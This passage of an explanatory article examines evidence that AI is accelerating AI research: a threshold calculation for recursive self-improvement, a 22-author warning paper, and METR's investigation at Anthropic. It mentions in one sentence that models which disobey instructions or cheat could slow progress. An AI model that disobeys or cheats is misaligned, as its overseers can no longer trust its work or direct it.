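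This is a fair challenge to the view that machines will take over all of science. It is less of an obstacle to faster AI research, which may rarely need an invention as fundamental as calculus. For example, the 33-fold gain in the NanoGPT contest came from 82 steps that averaged about 4% each.

### Where the 15% threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues tried to combine such evidence into one calculation. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, meaning people and computing together, had both tripled each year. Each doubling of effort therefore doubled efficiency, so r, the returns to research effort, was 1. In Epoch's data, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the ECI.

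For efficiency to keep tripling, research effort must keep tripling too. If companies add no people or chips, all of that growth has to come from the seven-point gain in capability. Spread evenly, a tripling over seven points is about 15% per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would match this rate if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

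In February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. In a survey that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of February 2025. Spreading the fourfold gain over those 16 points gives an estimated actual gain of 9% per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's own survey of technical workers, from May 2026, gave gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using a factor of two instead lowers the estimate to about 4% per point. Engineers' time is also only one input to research, so research as a whole should speed up less than their work does.

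The threshold could also be lower, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from roughly threefold to tenfold a year. If efficiency rose tenfold while research effort only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. But a tenfold gain in efficiency should alone add 15 points a year to the ECI, which would leave almost none of the index's growth to be explained by more computing, so the threefold estimate fits the index better.

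The gain per point may also have risen recently above its 9% average. Suppose AI doubled engineers' productivity over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled it again over the last four. The gain would have been 6% per point over the first 12 and 19% over the last four, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

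In a note published by METR (2026) in July, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They considered several possible bottlenecks, including data, computing and experiments, and found no overwhelming evidence for any of them.

AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing more. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of the companies' research budgets goes to running AI researchers. As an easier alternative to an experiment, they suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the people, twice the computing, or both.

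### A warning from 22 researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned governments on 28 September 2026, in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, that automating AI R&D could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The employees of AI companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

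Chan and colleagues base the warning partly on how much automation could enlarge the research workforce. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI systems, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They say there is only preliminary evidence that the extra labor would outweigh diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks.

Dong Jing summarises their calculation in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. Past data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research and similar returns continued, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

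The date depends heavily on r. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, as in the simplest research equation, and efficiency starts out tripling every year, a tenfold acceleration takes 1.7 years when r is 1.9 but 4.9 years when r is 1.2. Reaching it in a year and a half therefore requires an r near the top of the range or a faster start, such as a sudden jump in research effort when AI takes over the research.

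It also requires faster training. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that, according to Chan and colleagues, training runs of three months or more could slow progress, as could shortages of data and computing and models that disobey instructions or cheat.

According to Exame, they think the explosion has not begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry. The two statements are compatible. Cunningham and Whitfill pointed out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI research done without people.

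Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast their systems are improving and how they divide their research spending. They also want auditors inside the companies. These measures would supply much of the data that Cunningham and colleagues could not find.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

A few days earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

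METR published a more detailed investigation on 5 November 2026. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had probably caused most of the speedup.

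This is the most direct evidence so far of a loop, because METR looked for both a rising rate of progress and its cause. But it does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding in September. If progress is twice as fast and AI caused just over half of the extra speed, AI alone has made progress slightly more than 1.5 times as fast. At the bottom of METR's range, the figure is 1.15. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but credited the investigation to her colleagues, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

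METR's result seems to conflict with Epoch's steady 14 points a year, partly because METR could see models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz accepts that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised an estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Including a company's internal models only for the recent period can also exaggerate an acceleration. Suppose capability rises by 15 points a year and a company releases each model four months after finishing it. Adding its unreleased models at the end of the last year would raise that year's measured gain from 15 points to 20, which looks like a speed-up of a third although the rate of progress hasn't changed. A fair comparison also needs the dates when the company finished its earlier models. A single company can also improve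 faster than before because it is catching up with its rivals.

Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access. METR's measure also relies on well-specified tests, and Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to appear first in that kind of work.

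Even so, the report changed many forecasts. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In lectures that month, republished in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research.

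In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thought these changes were in the right direction but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He gave a somewhat less than 50% chance that a system able to automate all AI research would arrive that year. He warned that the past data are noisy and that a small error in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can move the predicted date a long way.
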